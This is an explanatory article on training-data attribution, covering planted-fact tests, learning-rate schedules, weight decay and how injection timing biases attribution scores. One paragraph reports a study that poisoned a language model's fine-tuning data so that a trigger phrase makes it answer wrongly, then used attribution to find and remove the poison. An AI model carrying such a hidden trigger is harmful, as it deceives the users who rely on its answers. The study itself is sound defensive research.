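# Injection timing, learning-rate schedules and recency bias in training-data attribution

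## How planted facts are used to test attribution methods

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output of a machine-learning model. If a language model names the founding year of a town, an attribution method gives every text in the training data a score for how much it contributed to that answer. These scores are hard to check, because nobody knows which texts caused the output of a model trained on a large share of the public web. Since 2022 researchers have worked around this by planting made-up facts in the training data. The model can only have learned such a fact from the planted text, so a good method should rank that text first. The result depends partly on when the model is trained on the planted text, since the size of the updates changes during training and later data overwrite some of what the model learned before.

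### Training in brief

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its parameters, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the average, over the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. That negative logarithm is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one given probability 0.01.

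The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. In a training step, the program takes a batch of texts, computes the gradient of their average loss and shifts all the parameters a little in a direction that should lower that loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Pretraining is the long first stage, which for the largest models covers tens of trillions of tokens. It is typically single-pass, meaning that each text, apart from duplicates, comes up once, at one identifiable step. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage of training on a smaller dataset.

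Few large models use the raw gradient. The usual optimizer for years has been AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017). It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. These averages are the optimizer state, and through them an example goes on affecting updates for some steps after its own. AdamW also applies weight decay, a slight shrinking of the parameters at every step. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write the update as

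θₜ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate, λ for the weight decay, m̂ and v̂ for the two running averages, and ε for a small constant that prevents division by zero. With λ at its typical value of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00025, each step shrinks the parameters by one part in 40,000. The shrinkage weakens whenever the learning rate falls, because η multiplies λ.

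Apte (2026) reports in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* that since 2025, the open frontier mixture-of-experts models with disclosed recipes have switched from AdamW to the Muon optimizer for their weight matrices, while keeping AdamW for parts such as the embeddings.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at one point in training. Many attribution methods use only a few checkpoints to represent the whole run.

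### Learning-rate schedules

The learning-rate schedule is the rule for how the learning rate changes during training. Nearly all schedules for language models start with a warmup, a linear climb from near zero to the peak rate, but they differ in what follows. The warmup takes 1–5% of the steps in pretraining, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Cosine decay follows half a wave of the cosine function. *WSM* (2025), a paper on merging checkpoints, gives the rule after warmup as

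η(t) = ½ η_peak (1 + cos(π (t − T_warmup) / (T_max − T_warmup)))

which reaches zero at the last step, T_max. Most developers stop the fall at a tenth of the peak instead. Bergsma and colleagues list GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 2 among the models trained that way. They themselves argue for a straight line down to zero: their 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss on 80 tokens per parameter with linear decay to zero than on 200 tokens per parameter with decay to a tenth.

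A step-drop schedule holds the learning rate at its peak and then cuts it abruptly. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) uses a version that stays at the peak for 80% of the run, then drops to about 32% of the peak for the next tenth and 10% of the peak for the last tenth. Warmup-stable-decay also holds the peak for most of the run, but lowers the rate smoothly over the last 10–20% of steps. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) points out that cosine decay needs the total number of steps fixed in advance. The practical advantage of warmup-stable-decay is that a developer can extend the flat phase at will.

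Sources disagree on which learning-rate schedule is now standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* names warmup-stable-decay, while most of the recipes Apte collected use a cosine schedule that ends near a tenth of the peak. The differences between schedules are large for someone planting facts. The table shows the learning rate as a percentage of its peak at three points in a run, ignoring warmup.

| Schedule | 10% through | 50% through | 95% through |
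|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to a tenth of the peak | 98 | 55 | 11 |
| Linear to zero | 90 | 50 | 5 |
| Step drop at 80% and 90% | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Warmup-stable-decay, linear to zero over the last fifth | 100 | 100 | 25 |

Two experiments that both plant a fact 95% of the way through training may do so at learning rates that differ by a factor of five, even if their schedules have the same peak.

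### Why natural knowledge has no answer key

Fact tracing is a form of attribution that looks for the training text that taught a model a given fact. The obvious check is to remove the suspected text, retrain the model and see whether it still produces the fact. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, say this requires too much computation to be practical for language models, and note that even the usual approximation, which retrains on random subsets of the data, takes hundreds of training runs.

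An easier check is to label the texts that state the fact and treat them as the right answer. Automatic labels contain errors, and a common fact may occur in thousands of documents, each with a small share of the effect. A deeper difficulty is that the texts that state a fact may not be the ones that influence the model most. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) took a finished model with 8 billion parameters, trained it for one more step on a single text, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Sentences labelled as stating the fact gave an average rise of 0.52%. Texts ranked highest by TrackStar, their gradient-based method, gave 0.90%, although many of them did not state the fact. One such text said that a man was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess for his native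 language. Because the extra step comes at the end of training, the experiment measures the effect a text would have if it came last, which may differ from its effect when it first appeared in training.

### The injection recipe

The planted-fact test dates from 2022, when Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues published *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They named the task of fact tracing and proposed a method for it called "novel fact injection". The experimenter finds or invents facts that a pretrained model does not know, writes training examples that state them, and fine-tunes the model until it has memorised them. Because the sources of each fact are now known, the experimenter can ask the model about a fact, have an attribution method rank the training examples, and check how high those sources rank.

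Their first dataset, FTRACE-TREX, uses real facts. It draws on T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they express, and turns the sentences into about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples. The model was mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters. A fact counted as new if the right answer was missing from the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards. But mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the model had probably already been trained on many of these "new" facts without retaining them well enough to rank the right answer in its top three.

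The second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, removes that doubt. Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities with names such as "entity-4" and linked them at random through 37 relations ("works for", "shares border with") to create 50,000 facts for the training set. Each entity has four spellings, two with Arabic and two with Roman numerals, and each relation has two wordings, so a question and its source often share few words. Because the links are random, the model cannot infer one fact from another. The model answered none of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards.

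Scoring every training example was too costly, so for each question the methods ranked a smaller pool: all the true sources, the 100 best matches from a word search, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 random others. The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the first true source and equals 100, on the percentage scale used here, when a true source always comes first. There were three main contenders:

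- BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words, gives rare ones more weight and never consults the model.
- TracIn, a gradient method, which in this version compares the gradient of a training example with that of the question at three checkpoints.
- Embedding similarity, which compares the model's internal representations of the two texts.

On real facts, the word search BM25 scored highest at 77.6, followed by embedding similarity at 64.3 and TracIn at 48.6. Using checkpoints from pretraining raised TracIn to 62.4, still below both. On synthetic facts the order reversed, with TracIn at 100, embedding similarity at 99.6 and BM25 at 87.7. The small pool inflates the scores of the two model-based methods because it holds every true source but only some of the competitors. BM25's score would be the same over the full data, so its lead on real facts would hold there, while the model-based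 methods' lead on synthetic facts is an upper bound. The reversal has no single cause, because the synthetic set both reduced the word overlap that helps BM25 and removed prior knowledge. Prior knowledge can leave a gradient method with little signal, since an example's gradient shrinks once the model already predicts it well (saturation).

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, then tested the labels. Fine-tuning a small model takes little enough compute to repeat, so they removed different sets of texts from FTRACE-TREX and fine-tuned mT5-small again. Removing the labelled true sources lowered accuracy on the chosen questions by 12%, while removing the texts picked by TRAK, their gradient-based method, lowered it by 34%. Yet TRAK had scored only 0.42 on the benchmark's own measure, against 0.77 for BM25. For real facts, then, a method can score lower on the retrieval test but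 better identify the texts that caused the model's answers. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts (the largest pyramid is in Giza, Giza is in Egypt) or pick up patterns of wording. A model can't work out random facts about invented entities by combining other facts, which is a good reason to prefer them for these tests.

Later work has also tested BM25, with mixed results. When Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *FASTTRACK*, enlarged the FTRACE-TREX pool to 10,000 examples, BM25 reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.40 and TracIn only 0.02. When Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million sentences, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.001, from 0.401 in a small pool. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, observe that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and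 trails them on others, and that the benchmarks differ in too many respects to show why. On their own invented facts, they raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the gradient method, by using a different loss for the gradients and scoring each document on only its ten strongest tokens. Much of the earlier failure seems to come from how the gradient methods computed and averaged their scores, so a test of timing has to hold those choices fixed.

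### Every fact arrives late

The recipe plants all its facts after pretraining has ended. This is still common practice because fine-tuning a model costs far less than pretraining one, and the experimenter can check beforehand that the model does not know the facts. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles for *DataDignity* and fine-tuned nine finished, publicly available models on them in three passes at a learning rate of 0.00002. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished model, Qwen3.5-4B.

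But a fact planted this way is learned under a new learning-rate schedule, often through several repetitions, and little or no other training follows to overwrite it. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and much of it has persisted through many later updates. It is an open question whether a method that finds the late-planted text would also find the text behind a fact learned early. The standard recipe cannot settle this, because every candidate in the ranking comes from the same late stage. If a method inflated the scores of all fine-tuning data tenfold, the ranking would not change.

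Natural facts are a poor substitute for the missing early planted facts. Akyürek and colleagues compared facts that mT5 learned during pretraining with facts it learned in fine-tuning, but the pretraining facts had 2.5 times as many source examples, and they warned that the comparison might not be informative. To vary timing alone, an experimenter has to choose the injection step, the training step at which the model sees the planted fact. A few groups have done this during a pretraining run.

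When facts enter training at different steps, late text can score higher because it had a larger effect on the final model (true recency) or because the attribution method misestimates that effect (estimator bias). Suppose a run lasts 100,000 steps. At step 10,000 the model sees a passage giving the founding year of an invented town, and at step 90,000 it sees a similar passage about another town. Suppose also that the experimenter can measure the real effects, and finds that the early passage raised the final model's log-probability of the right year by 0.1 and the late passage by 0.3. A method that returns scores of 0.1 and 0.3 is correct to favour the late text. A method that returns 0.1 and 0.9 shows estimator bias, because its score for the late passage is three times the real effect. Equal scores of 0.2 also show estimator bias, because they overstate the early passage's effect and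 understate the late one's.

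## Deciding what influence means when order matters

The example of the two towns assumed that an experimenter can measure the real effect of a passage on the final model, but several different quantities could be called the real effect. Statisticians long had little need to choose between them, because they worked with models whose loss has a single lowest point and trained until they reached that point. Every ordering of the data then leads to the same final parameters, and removing an example has the same effect wherever it appeared. Large language models meet neither condition. Wang, Song and colleagues point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) that the influence function, an estimate built from the final model's gradients and curvature, gives two copies of a text the same score even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at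 the end.

### Removing the example and replaying the run

Suppose a model sees example z at step s of a run that lasts T steps. The experimenter goes back to the parameters just before step s, takes that step without z, and repeats every later step with the same batches, in the same order, at the same learning rates. The effect of z is the difference between the two final models:

removal effect = L(q; θ′_T) − L(q; θ_T)

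Here L(q; θ) is the loss on a query q, such as the question about the town's founding year. The parameters are θ_T at the end of the original run and θ′_T at the end of the replayed run. A positive value means that z helped the model answer.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced the idea in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to find harmful examples in the training data of neural networks. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is training with the raw gradient of each batch.) They defined it as a difference in parameters. Wang and colleagues later defined it as a difference in loss and named it trajectory-specific leave-one-out. In both versions, the batch at step s has one fewer example, and no later example moves up to replace it.

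Hara and colleagues define influence by dropping the example from every step that used it, while Wang and colleagues drop it from a single step. The two definitions give the same result in single-pass training, but an experimenter who shows the model a planted fact five times has to decide whether to remove one showing or all five. Wang and colleagues trained a small network for three passes over images of handwritten digits and tried removing an image from only the last pass or from all three. The influence function gave the same scores in both cases, although the interventions differ.

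For training with the raw gradient, Hara and colleagues derived an approximation that shows where timing enters:

removal effect ≈ η_s ∇L(q; θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_T H_T) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(z; θ_{s−1})

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the gradient of the example's own loss ℓ when the model trains on it, and the learning rate η_s sets how far that gradient moves the parameters (η here already includes the division by the batch size). Each bracket represents one later training step. H_k is the curvature at step k, the matrix that describes how the batch's gradient changes as the parameters move, and I is the identity matrix. Where the curvature is positive and the learning rate is not too large, a later step brings the two versions of the model closer together. The query's gradient then converts the remaining difference in parameters into a difference in loss.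 Timing therefore affects influence through the learning rate at step s, the state of the model at that step and all the training that follows. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing, which loses much of its effect if many similar texts follow, because the model would have learned the same things from those.

Measuring an example's influence exactly requires rerunning all the training that follows it. Hara and colleagues did this for every example in training sets of 200, but Chang and colleagues consider it intractable for full-scale pretraining. Earlier injections require more retraining. A fact planted 10% of the way through a run requires repeating nine tenths of the training, compared with one tenth for a fact planted at 90%.

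Replaying the later batches unchanged makes sense when they come from a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own later training data, so removing one example could also change that data. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) separates the effect with later data frozen from the effect when the altered model collects new data, and constructs a small case in which the two have opposite signs. The two effects are the same when later data do not depend on the model, as in ordinary pretraining. But an experimenter who plants facts before a reinforcement-learning stage has to say which effect the test measures.

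### Averaging over data orders

The removal effect is specific to one training run and can be quite different when the same data is shuffled another way. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out scores across pairs of data orders and found correlations no higher than 0.11. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores for a small digit-recognition network are inconsistent across random seeds.

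A natural response is to average. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the output of a single run as

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

where S is the training set, ξ stands for everything random in training, including the order of the data, F(S) is the expected output over that randomness, and ε is the noise of the single run. The effect of an example is then the change in the expected output when the example leaves the training set:

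order-averaged effect = E[L(q; θ_T) without z] − E[L(q; θ_T) with z]

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), call this mean influence. It is one of several measures they propose for how the distribution of possible models changes when an example is removed from the training set. They argue that leave-one-out is noisy rather than broken. In their experiment, the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples were almost uncorrelated on individual models, but the averages over many random seeds agreed closely. Fixing the random seed does not remove the noise. Training is chaotic enough that a small change can lead to a very different final model, and with a fixed batch size, deleting one example shifts later examples into different batches.

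For someone choosing data for future runs, an example's average effect across training orders is probably more useful than its effect in one run, because a future run will have its own order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this by pruning 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Test accuracy rose more on average when they picked the images by their estimated effect averaged over ten models than when they picked them separately for each model.

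An injection test has a different purpose, and the average over all orders defeats it by counting the injection step as noise. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, raise the same objection to earlier measures of memorisation, which describe a model architecture in general and conceal the influence of timing in a particular model. Their own measure keeps two time indices, the step s at which the model sees a text and the checkpoint c at which the experimenter tests it:

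τ(s, c) = E[log p(z; θ_c) if seen at step s − log p(z; θ_c) if never seen]

The expectation is taken over the texts that the model sees at step s in one training run. Averaging over texts reduces the noise from individual examples while preserving any effect of the injection step. An experimenter can do the same by planting many facts at each injection step and comparing the group averages. This does not remove the noise shared by all the facts in a run, and measuring that noise requires more runs.

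### Crediting the change at the moment of the step

A cheaper approach is to look at the query's loss just before and just after the model trains on the example. With θ_s for the parameters after step s,

credit at the moment = L(q; θ_s without z) − L(q; θ_s) ≈ η_s ∇L(q; θ_{s−1}) · ∇ℓ(z; θ_{s−1})

where "without z" means that the model takes step s with z missing from the batch. This equals the removal effect if training stops immediately after step s. It leaves out all the brackets in the replay formula, so a passage that later training completely overwrites gets the same credit as one that survives to the end. TracIn adds up approximations of this quantity along the run.

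Lesci and colleagues call the quantity at c = s instantaneous memorisation and the quantity at c = T residual memorisation. They estimated both on Pythia, a suite of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and publicly available checkpoints. Instantaneous memorisation was stronger early in training and rose and fell with the cosine learning-rate schedule. Residual memorisation, measured at the end of the first pass through the data, was strongest for the texts the models had seen last. These results concern how well a model predicts the training text itself, which is narrower than how well it answers questions about that text. Even so, they show that the two quantities can rank early and late text in opposite orders in real language models. Even a perfectly accurate measurement of instantaneous memorisation would have misled anyone interested in the final model, because it would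 have favoured early text over late text.

### Adding one more step at the end

The extra training step that Chang and colleagues gave their finished 8-billion-parameter model is called a tail-patch step. It adds training instead of removing it:

tail-patch effect = p(answer; θ_T after one more step on z) − p(answer; θ_T)

Chang and colleagues kept the pretraining settings, started from the same checkpoint for each of the ten highest-ranked texts per question, and averaged the results over the texts and 5,415 factual questions. The average rise was 0.90% for TrackStar, 0.52% for sentences that state the fact, and 0.41% for sentences found by BM25. When the methods searched C4, the web text they had trained the model on, the rises were larger, at 2.11% for TrackStar and 0.83% for BM25.

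The test treats every text as if it came last, because its formula omits the step at which the model originally saw the text and uses the same learning rate and final parameters for every candidate. The test doesn't require the model to have seen the text at all. The 0.90%, 0.41% and 0.52% come from sentences in Wikipedia abstracts, a collection separate from the model's training set.

A text's history can still affect the result indirectly, through saturation. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with very common facts, which the model probably learned early. Among planted facts, saturation could perversely rank an early fact that the model has mostly forgotten above a late one that it still remembers well, because the model has less left to learn from the late one.

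Two later works support the tail-patch test as a measure of attribution quality. *LoRIF* (2026) compared it with the linear datamodeling score, which trains models on random subsets of the data and checks how well an attribution method predicts their outputs. The two measures rose and fell together across all attribution methods except similarity of internal representations. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the tail-patch test as its main metric and checks it against full retraining. These results are good evidence that a method with a high tail-patch score finds influential texts in general, but they provide little evidence about timing. Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret the linear datamodeling score as a test of mean influence, the effect averaged over training runs, so agreement with it cannot show that the tail-patch test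 treats early and late examples correctly.

The test is better suited to decisions about what to train on next, because a high tail-patch score is evidence that another step on the text would help now. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish a text's historical contribution from its future value, and note that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it. They also treat removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture as separate interventions that each need their own evidence.

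### A ten-step example

A model with one parameter shows how far these quantities can differ. It trains for ten steps, with a curvature of 1 at every step. The example's gradient is 1 whenever it is used, and the query's loss changes one for one with the parameter. Removing the example from step s shifts the parameter by η_s, and each later step k multiplies that shift by 1 − η_k.

At a constant learning rate of 0.1, an example seen at step 1 has nine steps after it, so its surviving effect is 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.039. An example seen at step 10 has none after it and keeps the full 0.100. If the rate instead falls linearly from 0.10 at step 1 to 0.01 at step 10, the effect of the first example is 0.10 × 0.91 × 0.92 × … × 0.99 = 0.063 and that of the last is 0.010, so the early example now has the larger effect.

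| Quantity | Constant rate, seen at step 1 | Constant rate, seen at step 10 | Falling rate, seen at step 1 | Falling rate, seen at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal with replay | 0.039 | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.010 |
| Average over all ten positions | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Credit at the moment | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| One more step at the end | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

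Credit at the moment matches the removal effect for the last step, because no steps follow it. For step 1, it is too high by a factor of 2.6 under the constant rate and 1.6 under the falling rate. In this model, credit at the moment therefore favours early examples, which is the opposite of a recency bias. The extra step at the end uses the last learning rate of each schedule, so within a schedule it gives the same value no matter when the model first saw the example. That value overstates the effect of step 1 by a factor of 2.6 under the constant rate and understates it by a factor of 6.3 under the falling rate.

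The falling rate does not always favour early examples. If the same fall from 0.10 to 0.01 takes 100 steps instead of ten, the first example's remaining effect is only about 0.0004, while the last example's is still 0.010. The additional steps shrink the early effect so much that the late example again has the larger one, as the last-seen texts did in Pythia. This simplified model also leaves out saturation, since it fixes the example's gradient at 1, whereas in a real run the gradient depends on what the network has already learned.

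### Specification mismatch and approximation error

When two attribution methods disagree, the usual suspicion is that at least one of them is inaccurate. The ten-step example contains no inaccuracy at all: every figure in the table is exact for its own quantity, apart from rounding. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, offer vocabulary for this. They define influence by three choices:

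- the behaviour to explain, for example the loss on a query or the score of one answer token
- the intervention on the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight
- the counterfactual training process, which turns that intervention into a changed model, for example by retraining or by a single extra step.

Together these form a specification, and the influence of an example is the expected change in the behaviour under that specification. Specification mismatch means that two methods estimate different quantities. Approximation error is the gap between a method's score and the exact value of the quantity it is meant to estimate. Disagreement between two methods indicates approximation error only if they share a specification, and even then it does not show which method is closer to the exact value.

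To separate the two sources of disagreement, Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing images whose loss has a single lowest point, which let them compute the quantities precisely. Starting from that point, they ranked 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 queries in two ways. One ranking used the exact change in the query's loss after a single training step on the image. The other used re-optimization, meaning the change in that loss once the image gains a little weight and the model settles at its new lowest point. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For the classifier, τ was 0.043, so the two rankings put a pair of images in the same order about 52% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance. For a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, τ was 0.058. Rankings based on one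 training step and on five were nearly identical, with τ at 0.957 for the classifier and 0.970 for the network.

For the classifier, neither side of the comparison depends on a rough estimate, but the re-optimization side is exact only for the response to a vanishingly small change in an image's weight, with a small constant added to the curvature for numerical stability. It does not measure the effect of actually removing the image. Although τ is near zero, the two rankings share many of their top images. Their highest-ranked 5% overlapped by 38% for the classifier and 28% for the network, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Fact tracing mostly uses the top of the ranking, so the practical disagreement may be milder than τ suggests.

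Which behaviour is measured can matter as much as which training process is studied. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on questions that included poisoned examples, which taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. They then used TracIn to find the poisoned examples, and scored its rankings on a scale where a random ranking gets about 0.1 and a perfect one gets 1. TracIn scored 0.87 when they computed its gradients from the score of the answer token, and 0.48 when they used the loss averaged over the whole response. Removing the top tenth of examples in the better ranking and fine-tuning again cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to 5%. This is a reason to measure a planted founding year by the year itself rather than by the whole sentence.

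Li and colleagues did not vary when the model saw an example, so their figures do not measure how much disagreement timing causes. Their distinction still shows that an injection test must specify the real effect in advance, because estimator bias is defined only relative to that effect. If the test concerns how a passage at its actual place in the run affected the final model, the real effect is the change from removing the passage and replaying the rest of the run, preferably averaged over many facts planted at the same step. A tail-patch score may then exactly measure the effect of one more training step at the end of the run and still be a biased estimate of the passage's effect at its original place.

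## Predicting from the learning-rate schedule what the final model keeps

A developer can roughly forecast what the final model keeps with almost no computation, without replaying the run for every injection step, which would take far too much. The learning-rate schedule and the weight decay, which a developer normally chooses before training, determine what fraction of each update remains in the final parameters. That fraction is quite informative about retention, the share of an example's gain that survives to the end of training, but it is misleading for text from early in a run and needs a correction there.

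### The final weights as an average of past updates

Each AdamW step shrinks the parameters slightly and then adds a scaled gradient. Write α_t = η_t λ for the shrinkage at step t and u_t for the scaled gradient m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε). The update from the first section becomes

θ_t = (1 − α_t) θ_{t−1} + α_t x_t, where x_t = −u_t / λ

This is an exponential moving average: the new value x_t enters with weight α_t, and everything already in the average shrinks to make room for it. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, described AdamW in this way. After two steps the parameters are

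θ_2 = (1 − α_2)(1 − α_1) θ_0 + (1 − α_2) α_1 x_1 + α_2 x_2

and after T steps they are

θ_T = c_0 θ_0 + Σ c_i x_i, where c_i = η_i λ ∏_{j>i} (1 − η_j λ)

Here c_0, the product of all the shrinkage factors, is the weight that remains on the random starting parameters. The coefficients, including c_0, add up to 1. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues derived this version for a changing learning rate.

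c_i is larger when the learning rate at step i is high and smaller when later learning rates are high. Weight decay affects only how much later steps shrink the update from step i, because the λ at the front of c_i cancels against the 1/λ inside x_i. Step i therefore contributes −η_i ∏_{j>i} (1 − η_j λ) u_i to the final parameters. As λ approaches zero, the product approaches 1, and the coefficients take on the shape of the learning-rate schedule.

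If the learning rate is constant, an update loses the same fraction of its weight at every later step. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) writes this as (1 − α)^a for an update a steps old. The number of steps over which the average effectively extends is 1/(ηλ), which is 40,000 for a learning rate of 0.00025 and a weight decay of 0.1. Dividing by the length of the run gives the normalised timescale

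τ = 1 / (η λ T)

where η is the peak rate. With those settings, a run of 200,000 steps has τ = 0.2.

### The same timescale under five schedules

With τ = 0.2, a long run and no warmup, the product in c_i is very close to exp(−A/τ), where A is the area under the rest of the schedule when the peak rate and the run length are both scaled to 1. At 10% of the way through a constant schedule, A is 0.9 and the exponential is exp(−4.5), or 0.011. At the same point in a linear decay to zero, A is 0.9²/2 = 0.405 and the rate is 0.9 of its peak, so the rate times the exponential is 0.9 × exp(−2.025) = 0.119.

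The table gives c_i divided by the product of the peak learning rate and the weight decay. A value of 1 would mean that the update was made at the peak rate and none of it was erased afterwards.

| Schedule | 10% through | 50% through | 90% through | Highest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.011 | 0.082 | 0.607 | at the end |
| Linear to zero | 0.119 | 0.268 | 0.098 | 55% through |
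| Cosine to a tenth of the peak | 0.103 | 0.285 | 0.116 | 51% through |
| Warmup-stable-decay, linear to zero over the last fifth | 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.441 | 80% through |
| Drop to 1% of the peak at 70% | 0.049 | 0.362 | 0.010 | just before the drop |

Under the constant rate, an update made at 90% of training has 55 times the weight of one made at 10%. Under linear decay, the early update has slightly more weight than the late one. Although the early update is made at a slightly lower learning rate under linear decay, it has about eleven times the weight it would have under the constant rate, because much less erasing follows.

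With linear decay to zero and a timescale τ below 1, the highest coefficient lies 1 − √τ of the way through the run. Reducing τ to 0.05 moves this peak from 55% to 78% of the way through. Doubling the weight decay or the number of steps halves τ, so two runs with the same learning-rate schedule can still give the most weight to different parts of the data.

### Cumulative weight decay as a limit on retention

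In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) study the product ∏(1 − η_j λ) by itself, calling it the cumulative weight decay. They prove that it falls below any chosen level ε once the number of later steps reaches ln(1/ε)/(λη̄), where λ is the weight decay and η̄ is the average learning rate. With an average rate of 0.00025 and a weight decay of 0.1, less than 1% of an update remains after about 184,000 steps.

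The proof concerns how much of an update remains in the parameters, but a model's behaviour could change faster or slower than that. Bordt and colleagues therefore trained a model with 124 million parameters on benchmark questions, some of them repeated 144 times, and then continued training on other text with four different weight decays. Each time, the model's advantage on the repeated questions disappeared faster than the cumulative weight decay predicted. This happened faster with higher weight decay, and their plots run from 120 steps at one extreme to 62,500 at the other. The model also forgot without any weight decay, so shrinkage is only one cause of forgetting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) offers a different kind of support for the link between weight decay and forgetting. Finished models trained with larger weight decay showed a smaller gap between their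 training loss and their held-out loss.

Bordt and colleagues then applied the calculation to models far too large for them to retrain. In OLMo-7B, an open model, updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. The same was true of updates from the first 10% in Meta's Llama 3 405B, assuming its weight decay was 0.1. They conclude that these models have probably forgotten the data from those periods.

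That conclusion is reasonable for a passage the model saw once, but it extrapolates a great deal from a small model. As Bordt and colleagues acknowledge, early data can also affect the final model by changing the parameters at which every later gradient is computed. The curvature terms in the previous section's replay formula capture this effect, but the cumulative weight decay has no such terms. A model that learned English grammar in the first tenth of a run keeps it after those updates decay because nearly every later text reinforces it, whereas the founding year of an invented town, stated once, is not reinforced.

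### The training re-evaluation curve

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured retention across whole training runs. They took the finished model and computed its loss on every training batch, in the order in which the model had seen them:

L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

where B_t is the batch from step t. They call the result the training re-evaluation curve. All the batches are random draws from the same mixture of text, so once the curve is averaged over neighbouring batches, the remaining differences come from position in the run. Equal retention of all batches would give a flat line. A batch that has left no trace has about the same loss as unseen text, and a dip marks a stretch of training that the final model still predicts unusually well.

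Bergsma and colleagues computed 578 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters and datasets of 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For a given type of schedule, the timescale τ largely determined the shape of the curve. When they varied the batch size, peak learning rate and weight decay separately in models with 610 million parameters, settings with the same τ produced nearly the same shape. This also held across model sizes. At 20 tokens per parameter and equal τ, the curve of a 3.3-billion-parameter model matched that of a 111-million-parameter model trained with a thousandth of the computation.

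A longer timescale moved the low point earlier, as the 1 − √τ rule also predicts for the coefficients. A shorter timescale made the dip narrower but deeper, and the total dip over the run stayed about the same. Training on more tokens per parameter made the dip shallower and shifted it slightly later. Changing AdamW's two running averages hardly altered the curve's shape, even with gradient averaging switched off. Curves for batches of 63 to 2,016 sequences looked alike, but the curve for 8,064 sequences was clearly different.

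The curve resembles the residual memorisation that Lesci and colleagues estimated in Pythia, because both concern how well the final model predicts a text it was trained on at a known step. It cannot replace a removal experiment, in which the model is retrained without batch B_t, because it does not measure how that batch affected the model's answers on other text or whether it changed later training. An early batch can have a re-evaluation loss as high as that of unseen text and still have affected what the model learned next.

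Bergsma and colleagues also did not measure single facts. Each point on the curve is an average over a whole batch, which held about a million tokens in some of their runs, and they did not compare factual text with other kinds. For planted facts, researchers can therefore use the curve as a guide to which injection steps to compare, but they have to ask the model about the facts to measure the size of the difference.

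### Why the coefficient fails early in training

The re-evaluation curve is roughly the mirror image of the coefficients late in training but not early on, so the coefficients alone don't determine retention. Bergsma and colleagues tried a cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls back to zero. The curve dipped where the coefficients were high and returned to the level of unseen text where they were zero, but the early dips were much shallower than expected from the coefficients.

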